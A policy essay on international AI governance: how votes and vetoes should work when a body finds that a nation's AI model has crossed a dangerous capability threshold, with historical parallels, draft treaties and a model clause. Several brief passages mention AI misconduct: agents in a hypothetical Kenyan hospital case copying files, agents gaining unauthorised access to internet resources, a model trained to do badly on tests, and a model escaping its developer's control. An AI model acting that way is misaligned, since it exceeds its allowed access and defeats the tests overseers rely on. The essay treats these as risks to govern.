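In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that no veto should protect a country that broke an agreement to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, and the two governments never reached an agreement. The United States now leads in AI and opposes international control of it. China says it supports a role for the United Nations, but that does not mean it would let other states outvote it.

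### The Baruch Plan

The General Assembly set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. Its twelve members were Canada and the eleven states then on the Security Council. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had chosen to lead the American delegation, presented a plan.

Under Baruch's plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, beginning with the uranium mines, and its inspectors would look for secret work. Once the system was running, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. A country that built a bomb illegally, or interfered with the authority, would be sure to be punished. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch told the commission. He added that he was concerned with the veto only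 as it affected atomic energy.

Baruch's proposal went further than excluding the accused state. Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, a party to a dispute abstains but its allies keep their vetoes. Baruch wanted to prevent any permanent member from using its veto to shield a violator, whether itself or an ally. Punishing a country would then presumably have taken any seven of the Security Council's eleven votes. The Soviet Union could count on its own vote and Poland's, so it would have needed three more members to withhold theirs to block punishment. The United States could expect most of the Council to take its side, so it was giving up a veto it did not think it would need. It would also have kept its bombs lawfully during the transition, while any other country that built one would have been a violator.

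Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and each government would punish violations under its own law. On 24 July he said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals in whole or in part. The Soviet Union objected to foreign control of its mines and factories as well as to losing the veto. In December Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, made a partial concession. He told the General Assembly that the veto belonged to the Security Council and that no government could use it to obstruct the inspectors' work, but he did not give up the veto over punishment.

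On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. No member had a veto in the commission, but its report was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had one. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's work, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

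Some American officials had thought from the start that the fight over the veto was pointless. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, believed that punishing the Soviet Union would mean war, and that no treaty clause could change that. He thought the language about punishment added nothing and would almost certainly make Moscow refuse. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, similarly wrote to Truman in July 1946 that the veto was irrelevant, because if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, up to declaring war. The commission conceded part of this in its report, noting that a violation might be grave enough to justify self-defence, which needs no vote.

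Acheson and Wallace had a strong case against quarreling over votes on punishment, but their argument is weaker against a vote on the facts. A capability finding would require the home state to stop work at a company under its own law. If it refused, other governments could impose sanctions or ban the model from their markets. They could justify these measures more easily with a formal finding than with only their own suspicions, but a home state with a veto could block the finding.

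We can't attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to the dispute over the veto alone. Stalin had made his bomb project an emergency priority in August 1945, and he would probably have refused intrusive foreign inspection under any voting rule. Still, the Soviet Union had good reason to distrust a rule that its rival had written and its rival's friends would apply.

### What the two governments say now

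In the Security Council on 23 September 2026, the United States rejected a "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the statement also applied to existing AI. President Trump has also said that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch.

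These statements leave little room for a body that could halt an American company's work, even if the United States had a vote in it. Recent talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, also suggest that voting rules are not Washington's main objection. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so the United States can already block any proposal. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026) reported in November that the United States nevertheless opposed legally binding rules and preferred voluntary guidelines. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter's summary of press reports, says the United States had proposed in a working paper five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. The members settled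 on a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, because some would not accept the word "negotiate".

A government might be more cautious about accepting binding rules on weapons it expects to use in war than on a company's chatbot. But if the United States resists such rules even where it can block decisions, the promise of a veto might not be enough to bring it into an AI agreement.

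China is publicly more supportive of international institutions than the United States is. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports United Nations discussions on creating an international body to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The 2023 text also calls for respect for national sovereignty and an equal say for all countries, large and small.

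China risks little by supporting a UN role, because it has a veto in the Security Council and General Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind it. An "equal say" could mean that a majority can overrule China, or that every state can object to decisions that concern it. China's emphasis on sovereignty suggests the second meaning. China also did not join the leaders' call of September 2026 when the call was launched.

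Both countries have rejected judgments from tribunals in which they had no vote. In August 1946, two months after Baruch's speech, the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over its legal disputes. The Senate insisted on an exception for domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America", which allowed the country to judge part of its own case. In 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The American government had already withdrawn from the proceedings, and that October it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment.

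China joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. The convention provides for compulsory arbitration of many disputes, and in 2013 the Philippines used it to challenge China's claims in the South China Sea. China refused to take part. The arbitrators ruled largely for the Philippines in July 2016, and China declared the ruling null and void.

Yet both countries complied with WTO rulings they could not block, on steel and on rare earths. Complying cost them little commercially, and the winning side could lawfully have retaliated if they had not. Halting a leading AI model would cost far more, and both governments connect AI with national security, so their behaviour over Nicaragua and the South China Sea is probably the better guide.

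### From Washington to Shenzhen

The two governments have been more willing to talk. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, each side announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost the same except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and the next exchange is due by November.

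The United States and China can exchange views without voting, so neither risks losing a vote. The planned AI incident channel might eventually raise the question of who decides. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for alerting each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

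That would be a kind of shared threshold, but each government would presumably decide whether an incident at one of its own companies had crossed it. The injured country might not be told if the home state judged the incident too small to report, or if the company had not told its government. This would still be a worthwhile first step, because two governments that had argued for a few years about which incidents count as serious would be better prepared to write a threshold that someone else could apply.

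Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November, the week before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that "our interests will not always coincide". If American and Chinese evaluators came to trust the same tests, the two countries would have less to dispute in a capability finding, though sharing methods is a much smaller step than sharing results.

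Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed, at their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out.

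The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had been adamant that regulation would help China win the AI race. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The two presidents were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

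So the American position may have softened over two months, though only towards China. Trump's words suggest a bargain between two governments, with no third party to judge either. With only two members, excluding the accused state would leave its rival to decide alone, so neither government would have much reason to accept such a rule.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, thought even less was possible. Before the Shenzhen meeting, he said the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

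### Two draft treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, has helped produce two draft agreements meant to stop anyone from building an AI that far surpasses humans. The two drafts have very different voting rules.

The earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the other ten seats would go to elected states. Under Article III, each member would have one vote and none would have a veto. A majority could send inspectors to a suspect site at short notice, and appointing or recalling the director-general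 would take a two-thirds vote.

Article III contains no exception for a vote about a member's own territory, but this would rarely matter. A majority is eight votes whether all 15 members vote or the accused state is excluded and only 14 do. In either case, the United States could stop an inspection of its own territory only if seven other members refused to support it. The accused state's vote could matter if the rule counted only votes cast and other members were absent or abstained.

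The same draft also gives the agency a power close to making a capability finding. Governments would have to report medium-sized training runs to the agency in advance and let it monitor them. If the monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency could order a pause until it considered the training safe. The article that grants this power does not require a council vote for a pause. An American government would therefore face an order from international officials and would need the support of other members to do anything about it.

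In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team proposed a coalition led by the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus. Each member could veto decisions by the technical body that coordinates restrictions and inspections. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, could therefore each protect those companies.

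Scher and colleagues defend this structure as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities". They argue that the United States and China are essential to any agreement, so it must accommodate the strategic interests of both. They also want to limit how many states must approve a change, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Two governments can reach consensus more easily than fifteen, but the council is supposed to grow. If each new member received a veto, every addition would make consensus harder, and the founders would have a reason to keep others out.

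The veto would do less damage in this agreement than in a body that makes capability findings, because most of the restrictions would apply without one. The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. This limit is low. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as many operations, and gpt-oss-120B, an American one, about five times. Developers in both countries would be forbidden to train new models on that scale from the first day, without a vote.

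Requiring consensus favours whatever rule is already in force. If training may continue until the members find a model dangerous, a state can protect its developer by vetoing the finding. If large training runs are banned unless the members agree to allow them, neither state can relax the ban without the other's consent.

Scher and colleagues say that better methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a limit that is safe when the agreement begins might later become too high. Lowering it would take a new decision, which either country could block. The earlier draft handles this better because it would let the director-general change the limit at once in an emergency, for thirty days, after which a simple majority of the council members voting could keep the change.

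A veto could also stop the members from agreeing that one of them had cheated. Suppose American intelligence found a secret Chinese data centre running forbidden training. China could deny it and veto any finding by the technical body. Scher and colleagues anticipate such distrust and support each country's own efforts to verify compliance, through intelligence agencies as well as inspections. The United States could reach its own conclusion without China's agreement, then impose sanctions, resume its own training or, as the proposal allows, try to disrupt the Chinese project.

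Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, Washington and Moscow discussed complaints in a joint commission where neither could outvote the other. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty. Russia denied it, and the commission could not settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

Under the missile treaty, each country judged for itself whether the other was complying. This worked for much of the treaty's three decades because both had destroyed their missiles and wanted the other to stay disarmed. But the only real remedy for a violation was to end the treaty. The injured side could then restore the balance by building its own missiles, whereas a country that discovered a secret AI project late might already be too far behind. On MIRI's view of superintelligence, resuming the race would also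 be a disaster for everyone.

### A veto as the price of joining

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These are guesses, but the order is plausible, and it means an agreement without both countries would gain little time. If it takes a veto to persuade them to join, the other members may do better to concede it than to keep an ideal voting rule without them.

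The American constitution makes an exclusion rule harder to accept, because ratifying a treaty takes two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. A president would have to persuade senators from both parties that foreign governments should be able to stop an American company's work while the American delegate could not vote. The executive can make some agreements without the Senate, but a later president could easily abandon them. China's leaders would not need to win such a vote, though they would have to explain to their own public and military why they had let foreigners decide.

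A veto can also keep a country engaged after it has joined, because a country that can easily protect its vital interests has less need to sabotage the institution. The Soviet Union used its Security Council veto dozens of times in the Council's first years and did not leave the UN. The United States, which had lost the power to block WTO rulings, stopped the appointment of judges instead.

These are good reasons for giving a great power a veto over what it must do, but they do much less to justify a veto over findings of fact. Such a veto would be a bigger problem in AI than in the Security Council, which spends much of its time on conflicts in countries that have no veto. The United States and China are home to most of the developers whose models might cross a high threshold. If both could veto findings about their own companies, they could block nearly every case the body existed to decide.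 Other members would have accepted inspections and limits while the two leading countries remained free to ignore them. Smaller states might still join for information or access to technology, but they could not honestly tell their citizens that the agreement would halt a dangerous model.

The United States would not necessarily refrain from vetoing a finding against it so that China would do the same next time. Before the WTO introduced its reverse vote, losing countries sometimes let trade rulings through for that reason, but they had many disputes of modest value to trade off against one another. A country asked to halt its best AI model would be giving up something very valuable for a favour it might never be able to collect.

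As a compromise between a veto and a majority that can halt anything, a state could give up its vote on findings about its own developers' models but keep a say over some of the consequences. If it could still contest the length of a halt, it would have less to fear from exclusion. It might prefer an unwelcome finding about its own developer's model to having no findings about its rival's models.

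Governments that can't persuade either country to give up its vote could still apply pressure through trade. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the members of the European Union make access to their combined markets depend on testing and independent audits. These countries would not need an American or Chinese vote to do this. If American companies were going to face foreign tests anyway, Washington might see more reason to join a body where its experts could argue about those tests. It might also retaliate with tariffs, and some of the countries might then back down.

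### When a state might accept exclusion

A rough calculation helps show why exclusion is harder for the leading country to accept than for the one behind it. Suppose that without an exclusion rule each country would veto findings about its own models, so no halt would ever happen. With the rule, whichever country's model crossed the threshold first would have to halt. Let *p* be one country's estimate of the chance that this model would be its own, *L* be what it would lose from its own halt, and *G* be what it would gain from its rival's halt. On average the country benefits from the rule if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently if *G*/*L* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

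If the United States thought there was a 70% chance that its own model would be first, it would accept the rule only if it valued a Chinese halt more than 2.3 times as highly as it feared an American one, or nine times as highly if it thought the chance was 90%. If China put its own chance at 30%, it would accept the rule even if it valued an American halt only half as highly as it feared its own. These percentages are illustrative, and the calculation ignores the possibility that a country might cheat or that the voters might be biased.

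Each government's answer depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks the model would be. If the US government believed that an American model might escape its developer's control, it would lose less by halting the model and gain more from being able to halt a Chinese one. If it thought the danger was great enough, it would want to halt the American model anyway and would have no use for a veto. A president who calls the technology almost completely good will put a high value on *L*.

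Binding the rival equally would also help, but the same wording can affect the two countries differently. If a halt stopped only the country whose model had crossed the threshold, the other could go on training and overtake it. The agreement could instead forbid both countries to train anything beyond the threshold as soon as one of them reached it. The leader would then know that nobody could pass it, though its rival could still catch up. Scher and colleagues, who want both countries to stop, list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal.

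Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Even if they are right, a government can want restraint and still distrust the people who would vote on it. The Soviet Union might have been safer in a world without atomic bombs, but it did not have to trust a Council in which it could count on two of eleven votes.

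Better evidence could reduce that distrust. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Who votes on a finding matters less when it rests on measurements that both countries accept. Each country would probably also insist on a say in the council's membership before it gave up its vote, because the United States would worry about a council full of its critics and China about one full of American allies.

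A more radical answer is to take the decision away from governments. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Since no state would have a vote, neither the United States nor China could object that the other had kept its vote. But the developer's home state would still have to enforce a halt, and it might ignore an assembly of foreign citizens even more readily than a council of foreign governments.

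The best time to agree on exclusion would be before either country knew whose model would cross the threshold first. That time may have passed for hacking, since OpenAI has already said that an American model meets OpenAI's own highest level. If developers in both countries still seem far from reaching an ability, each government might be unsure enough of its lead to care more about stopping the other than about protecting itself.

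## How could an exclusion clause for AI capability findings be written?

If the United States and China agreed to give up their votes on their own developers' models, the wording of the clause would determine how much power they gave up. A state without a vote on the finding might still stop the review from starting, deny that it was the accused, or delay funding for the tests.

### Which decisions to cover

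A case could require four decisions: whether to open a review, whether the model has crossed the threshold, how long a halt should last, and what to do if the home state refuses to order one.

Any member should be able to open a review by asking for one, without a vote. If a vote were needed, the accused state and its allies could keep anyone from gathering evidence. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site needs consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own data centres. They modelled this on the chemical weapons treaty but left out its reverse vote, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

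Governments might still be reluctant to ask for tests, as they have been over chemical weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would make testing routine, so that no government would have to accuse another. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that evaluate models, would audit every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, at intervals during its development.

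Excluding the accused state is easier to justify in the vote on the finding than in the vote on how long a halt should last, which is partly a political choice. One compromise is a short automatic halt, after which the whole council, including the accused state, votes on whether to extend it. If the halt continued until members voted to end it, a rival with a few allies could keep it going indefinitely. A halt that lapses by default is riskier if the model is dangerous, but a leading AI state is more likely to accept it.

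Penalties need no collective vote. The treaty could let each member close its own market to a developer whose home state ignores a halt, so the accused state would have no penalty vote to block.

### Who decides which state is the accused

The treaty could define the accused state, by default, as the one where the developer is incorporated, but someone would have to rule on exceptions. A chair might hesitate to rule against a powerful member. A panel of jurists would be more independent but slower.

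The jurists should therefore have only a few days to name another state. If they missed the deadline, the presumption would stand, so nobody would gain by delaying them.

Whichever method the drafters choose, they should add that no member may vote on the ruling or veto it. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter has no such rule, so a permanent member can use the double veto to avoid abstaining.

### Whose votes count

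The clause should probably take away the accuser's vote as well as the accused state's. In a 15-member council, that leaves 13 voting members, and three quarters of 13, rounded up, is ten.

The clause has to require three quarters "of the members entitled to vote". If it required three quarters "of all members", the finding would need 12 of the 13 remaining votes, and two friends of the accused state could defeat it.

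*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), by Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, suggests another way to avoid requiring unanimity. The treaty could designate a subset of signatories whose agreement is enough to relax limits on AI. If the subset were fixed, states would not have to argue about who is a party. But the United States and China would both insist on belonging to it, and then each would vote on its own case.

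### What the accused state keeps

A state that loses its vote should still receive the accusation promptly, present its own evidence and speak to whoever makes the finding. Scher and colleagues would give a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to provide clarification, compared with ten days under the chemical weapons treaty. Five days may be enough to say which version of a model entered a hospital network but is too short to repeat a difficult series of tests, so the accused state should be able to add evidence until the experts decide.

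The accused state should also be able to publish a written dissent alongside the finding, so that other governments and customers can judge whether its reasons are good.

Finally, the clause needs a way to correct mistakes. The experts may have tested the wrong version or misread a result. A fresh group of experts could check for these errors without reopening the whole case. The halt should continue during this review, because otherwise every accused state would request one to gain time, as a state can by appealing an aviation ruling. A deadline would protect the accused state against delay by the experts. Time during which the accused state withholds evidence should not count toward the deadline, because otherwise the state could simply wait for it to pass.

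### A vote by governments or a finding by experts

The drafters could have governments vote on the finding after hearing from experts, or let the experts make a finding that stands unless governments vote to reject it (a reverse vote). The two methods leave the accused state in very different positions.

If a finding needs the support of ten of 13 governments, four allies of the accused state can defeat it. In a reverse vote, where an expert finding stands unless seven of the 13 reject it, the accused state needs seven allies. Abstentions also hurt a finding in an ordinary vote but help it in a reverse vote.

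A reverse vote also makes a rival's vote less important. In an ordinary vote on an American model, China might cast the tenth vote, and the United States could say that its main competitor had decided the case. In a reverse vote, the experts' finding would stand without China's support, and China could only decline to help reject it.

The drawback is that the experts become very powerful. Finke points out that governments might disagree with an expert council about which dangers matter most or how cautious to be. They would see its decisions as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join. He considers giving the experts narrower questions instead. For a capability finding, the experts would decide whether the model passed tests set out in an annex, not whether it is too dangerous.

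But writing those tests is difficult. Finke says there is no specification of capability levels that would hold up against people trying to get round it, which is one reason he prefers limits on computing power. For example, a developer might train a model to do badly on the published tests. So the experts would need some freedom to change the tests, and governments would worry about how the experts used that freedom.

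*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends that safety institutes, not governments, decide whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. If they decide that it does, states must make sure its development pauses. The paper does not explain what happens if the American institute clears a model that other institutes reject. If each institute made the final decision on its own country's models, the home state would again be judging its own case.

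### Appointments, money and access

A government that cannot block a finding may try to block the appointment or funding of the people who make it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council appoints the head of the technical body and adopts the budget, both by consensus. Even if the draft removed each country's veto over findings, either country could still leave the tests unfunded or the post empty, much as the United States blocked the appointment of WTO judges.

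The clause could let each member put two experts on a standing list without anyone's approval. For each case, the secretariat would draw nine by lot, leaving out those from the accused state and the accuser. With 15 members, this leaves 26 names to draw from. The secretariat should also exclude anyone who recently worked for the developer or a competitor, though the figures below ignore this.

The number of experts who must agree then matters. In the worst case, all experts vote as their governments wish. The table shows how often, in that case, three allies of the accused state would have enough experts on the panel to block a true finding, and how often six hostile governments would have enough to force a false one.

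| Experts who must agree | Three allies can block | Six hostile governments can force a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 1% | 39% |
| 6 of 9 | 8% | 13% |
| 7 of 9 | 33% | 3% |

Requiring six of the nine experts to agree looks like the best compromise, because requiring seven would let three allies block a true finding in a third of all cases. Real experts would be more independent than this estimate assumes, and the council could still reject a false finding.

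The treaty could keep last year's budget in force until members adopt a new one. Members could also pay for two years of tests when they join, so that the body could keep operating for a while if a large contributor stopped paying. These rules would work equally well with an ordinary vote, which also depends on evidence that someone must pay for.

A voting rule cannot give inspectors access to a model. Scher and colleagues would require a state to open a suspect site within 24 hours, but both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. Their technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors to prevent delays, but a state could obstruct an inspection by approving too few people.

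The treaty therefore has to specify what happens when the home state refuses access. Under *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a developer must convince the institutes that its model does not pose an unacceptable risk, so a developer that shows them nothing cannot pass. A capability finding, by contrast, normally requires proof that the model crossed the threshold. The drafters could keep that burden of proof but require a halt for as long as the refusal lasts. This would penalize the refusal without treating it as proof of anything about the model.

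### A model clause

The following text is the author's illustration, not an official proposal. It uses a reverse vote to reduce the influence of the accused state's allies.

1. **Review.** Any member, or the technical staff, may open a review of a named model without a vote.
2. **Accused member.** The accused member is the state where the developer is incorporated. Within five days, three jurists may instead name another member that has the real power to stop the developer. No member may vote on their decision or veto it.
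3. **Evidence.** The accused member receives the request at once and may submit evidence and address the experts. It must give them access to the model within 14 days. If it refuses, it must halt work on the model until it grants access.
4. **Finding.** Within 60 days of the request, nine experts chosen by lot apply the tests in the annex, using whatever evidence they have. A finding that the model has crossed the threshold needs six of them. No expert may come from the accused member or from a member that requested the review.
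5. **Council.** The finding takes effect after seven days unless more than half of the members entitled to vote reject it. The accused member and any member that requested the review may not vote and do not count in the total.
6. **Halt.** The accused member must then halt work on the model for 90 days. During a halt, no member may let its developers take another model past the same threshold. The Council may extend the halt by up to 90 days at a time if three quarters of all members agree. Every member may vote on an extension.
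7. **Errors.** The accused member may publish a dissent and ask nine new experts to correct an error. The halt continues while they work, but ends if they have not upheld the finding within 30 days. Days on which the accused member withholds evidence do not count.
8. **Refusal and withdrawal.** If the accused member ignores a halt, any member may close its market to the developer. Withdrawal takes effect 12 months after notice, or when a pending review or halt ends, if that is later.

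### Three runs of the Kenyan case

The hypothetical case in which an American company's agents copied files from a Kenyan hospital shows what each paragraph of the clause does. In the first two versions of the case, the company cooperates and the experts find that its model crossed the threshold.

| Step | United States has no allies | United States has three allies | United States refuses access and leaves |
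|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Kenya's request opens it | Kenya's request opens it | Kenya's request opens it |
| Accused member | United States, as state of incorporation | United States, as state of incorporation | United States, as state of incorporation |
| Access | Granted by day 14 | Granted by day 14 | Refused, so a halt is due from day 14 |
| Experts | At least six find the threshold crossed | At least six find the threshold crossed | Probably no finding |
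| Council | Nobody rejects the finding, which stands | 3 of 13 reject it, 7 needed, so it stands | Probably nothing to vote on |
| First halt | 90 days | 90 days | Ignored, and others may close their markets |
| Extension | 14 of 15 in favour, 12 needed, passes | 11 of 15 in favour, 12 needed, fails | No 90-day halt to extend |

Even when the United States has no allies, the halt could take 67 days to begin, and the company could keep working on the model until then. Drafters could shorten the deadlines or let the experts order an earlier pause, as Scher and colleagues propose for training runs. An earlier pause would reduce the danger, but it would also interrupt some developers' work on models that later proved to be below the threshold.

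Someone would also have to check that the company had stopped. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre could keep a record of what its chips do, and that inspectors could repeat some of the recorded work in another data centre that both sides trust. They admit that a data centre trusted by both sides would be hard to create. Simpler checks, such as visits and interviews, might miss work that had moved elsewhere.

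The United States cannot block the finding with three allies. Under a reverse vote, it would need four more. The finding would also pass under an ordinary vote, but with exactly the number of votes needed.

The allies do end the halt after 90 days, because an extension falls one vote short. This happens because the accused state can vote on an extension and the extension needs a three-quarters majority. If it needed only two thirds, or ten of 15 votes, the halt would continue. Drafters who worry more about a dangerous model than about the United States refusing to join should choose two thirds.

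The United States might find three such allies among its technology partners. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November 2026. But two months earlier, Australia, Singapore and the Emirates had also signed the leaders' call for control of frontier AI, so cooperation on chips does not show how a government would vote on a halt.

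In the third run, the United States refuses access. The experts have only Kenya's server logs and the public version of the model. This evidence probably won't persuade six of them, but the clause still requires a halt from day 14 because of the refusal. Suppose the United States ignores the halt too and gives notice that it is leaving. It remains legally bound for at least 12 months, but the company carries on, and the other members can only close their markets to the company.

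It is hard to decide how much notice a state should give before withdrawing. Finke recommends four months, partly because developers have built a leading data centre in about that time. He wants members to be able to leave quickly if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. Scher and colleagues want 12 months to protect the members who stay, and would require the departing state to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips during that time. A government that was leaving to keep building AI would be very unlikely to comply.

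Paragraph 8 also stops a state from escaping a pending case by resigning. Finke describes a similar rule in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which keeps a departing state bound while it is a party to an armed conflict. No state has tried to leave that treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so the rule is untested.

North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 is a less encouraging example. Many members have never recognised the withdrawal, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions after a nuclear test in 2006, but North Korea continued to develop its weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could each install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently shut the centres down. If the two governments ever agreed to this, it might make leaving an agreement much harder.

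### Could rivals use findings as a weapon?

A government could use the clause to hurt a competitor. China, or an ally acting for it, might request repeated reviews of American models, hoping to delay them or learn how they work.

Several parts of the clause make this harder. The accuser loses its vote and its experts. Six experts have to agree, using tests that members accepted before the case began. If six hostile governments obtained a false finding, the other seven could reject it. The accused state can have errors corrected. The first halt is short, and no rival may lawfully overtake the accused state while it lasts.

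The drafters could also limit repeated requests. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Requiring new evidence for a second review of the same model might work better, because a fixed number of inspections could run out before a serious case arose. Routine testing of every large model would help most, because American models would then face no more reviews than comparable Chinese ones, regardless of either country's rivals.

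These safeguards still leave secrets at risk, because an expert chosen by China might have to examine an unreleased American model, or vice versa. The experts could submit their tests and receive only the results, but Scher and Thiergart count protecting both sides during an evaluation among the main difficulties. A rival could also keep its vote by acting through a friendly state, although the reverse vote makes the rival's vote less useful.

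### Would an outvoted state comply?

A government that believes its security depends on a model may refuse to halt it whatever the other members decide. The United States seems likely to respond this way. President Trump, speaking in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 about attempts to "control and stifle" AI, said "We won't allow that to happen, frankly," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

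The clause is meant to make it easier for the accused state to comply. It keeps the first halt short, gives that state a vote on any extension and holds its rivals below the same threshold. But the limit on rivals depends on being able to detect secret work, and a government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a strong reason to resume the halted work.

Exempting military models would remove one reason for refusing, but a government could then avoid a review by declaring a company's most capable model to be military as soon as someone requested one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* says a treaty should ideally cover military and civilian models alike. Covering both would close this loophole but make the United States and China less likely to join.

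The other members can make refusal expensive by closing their markets. This might work against a company that earns much of its money abroad, but it would do little against a model that a government paid for and used itself. The home state could also retaliate.

Scher and colleagues go much further. Their draft would allow members to sabotage a forbidden project or attack its data centres if sanctions and other measures failed. The Executive Council would then review whether the action was necessary and proportionate. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a ruling against its own attack. Such an attack on a nuclear-armed state could also start a war. A milder clause avoids that danger, but it could not stop a powerful government that is willing to lose foreign customers to keep its model.
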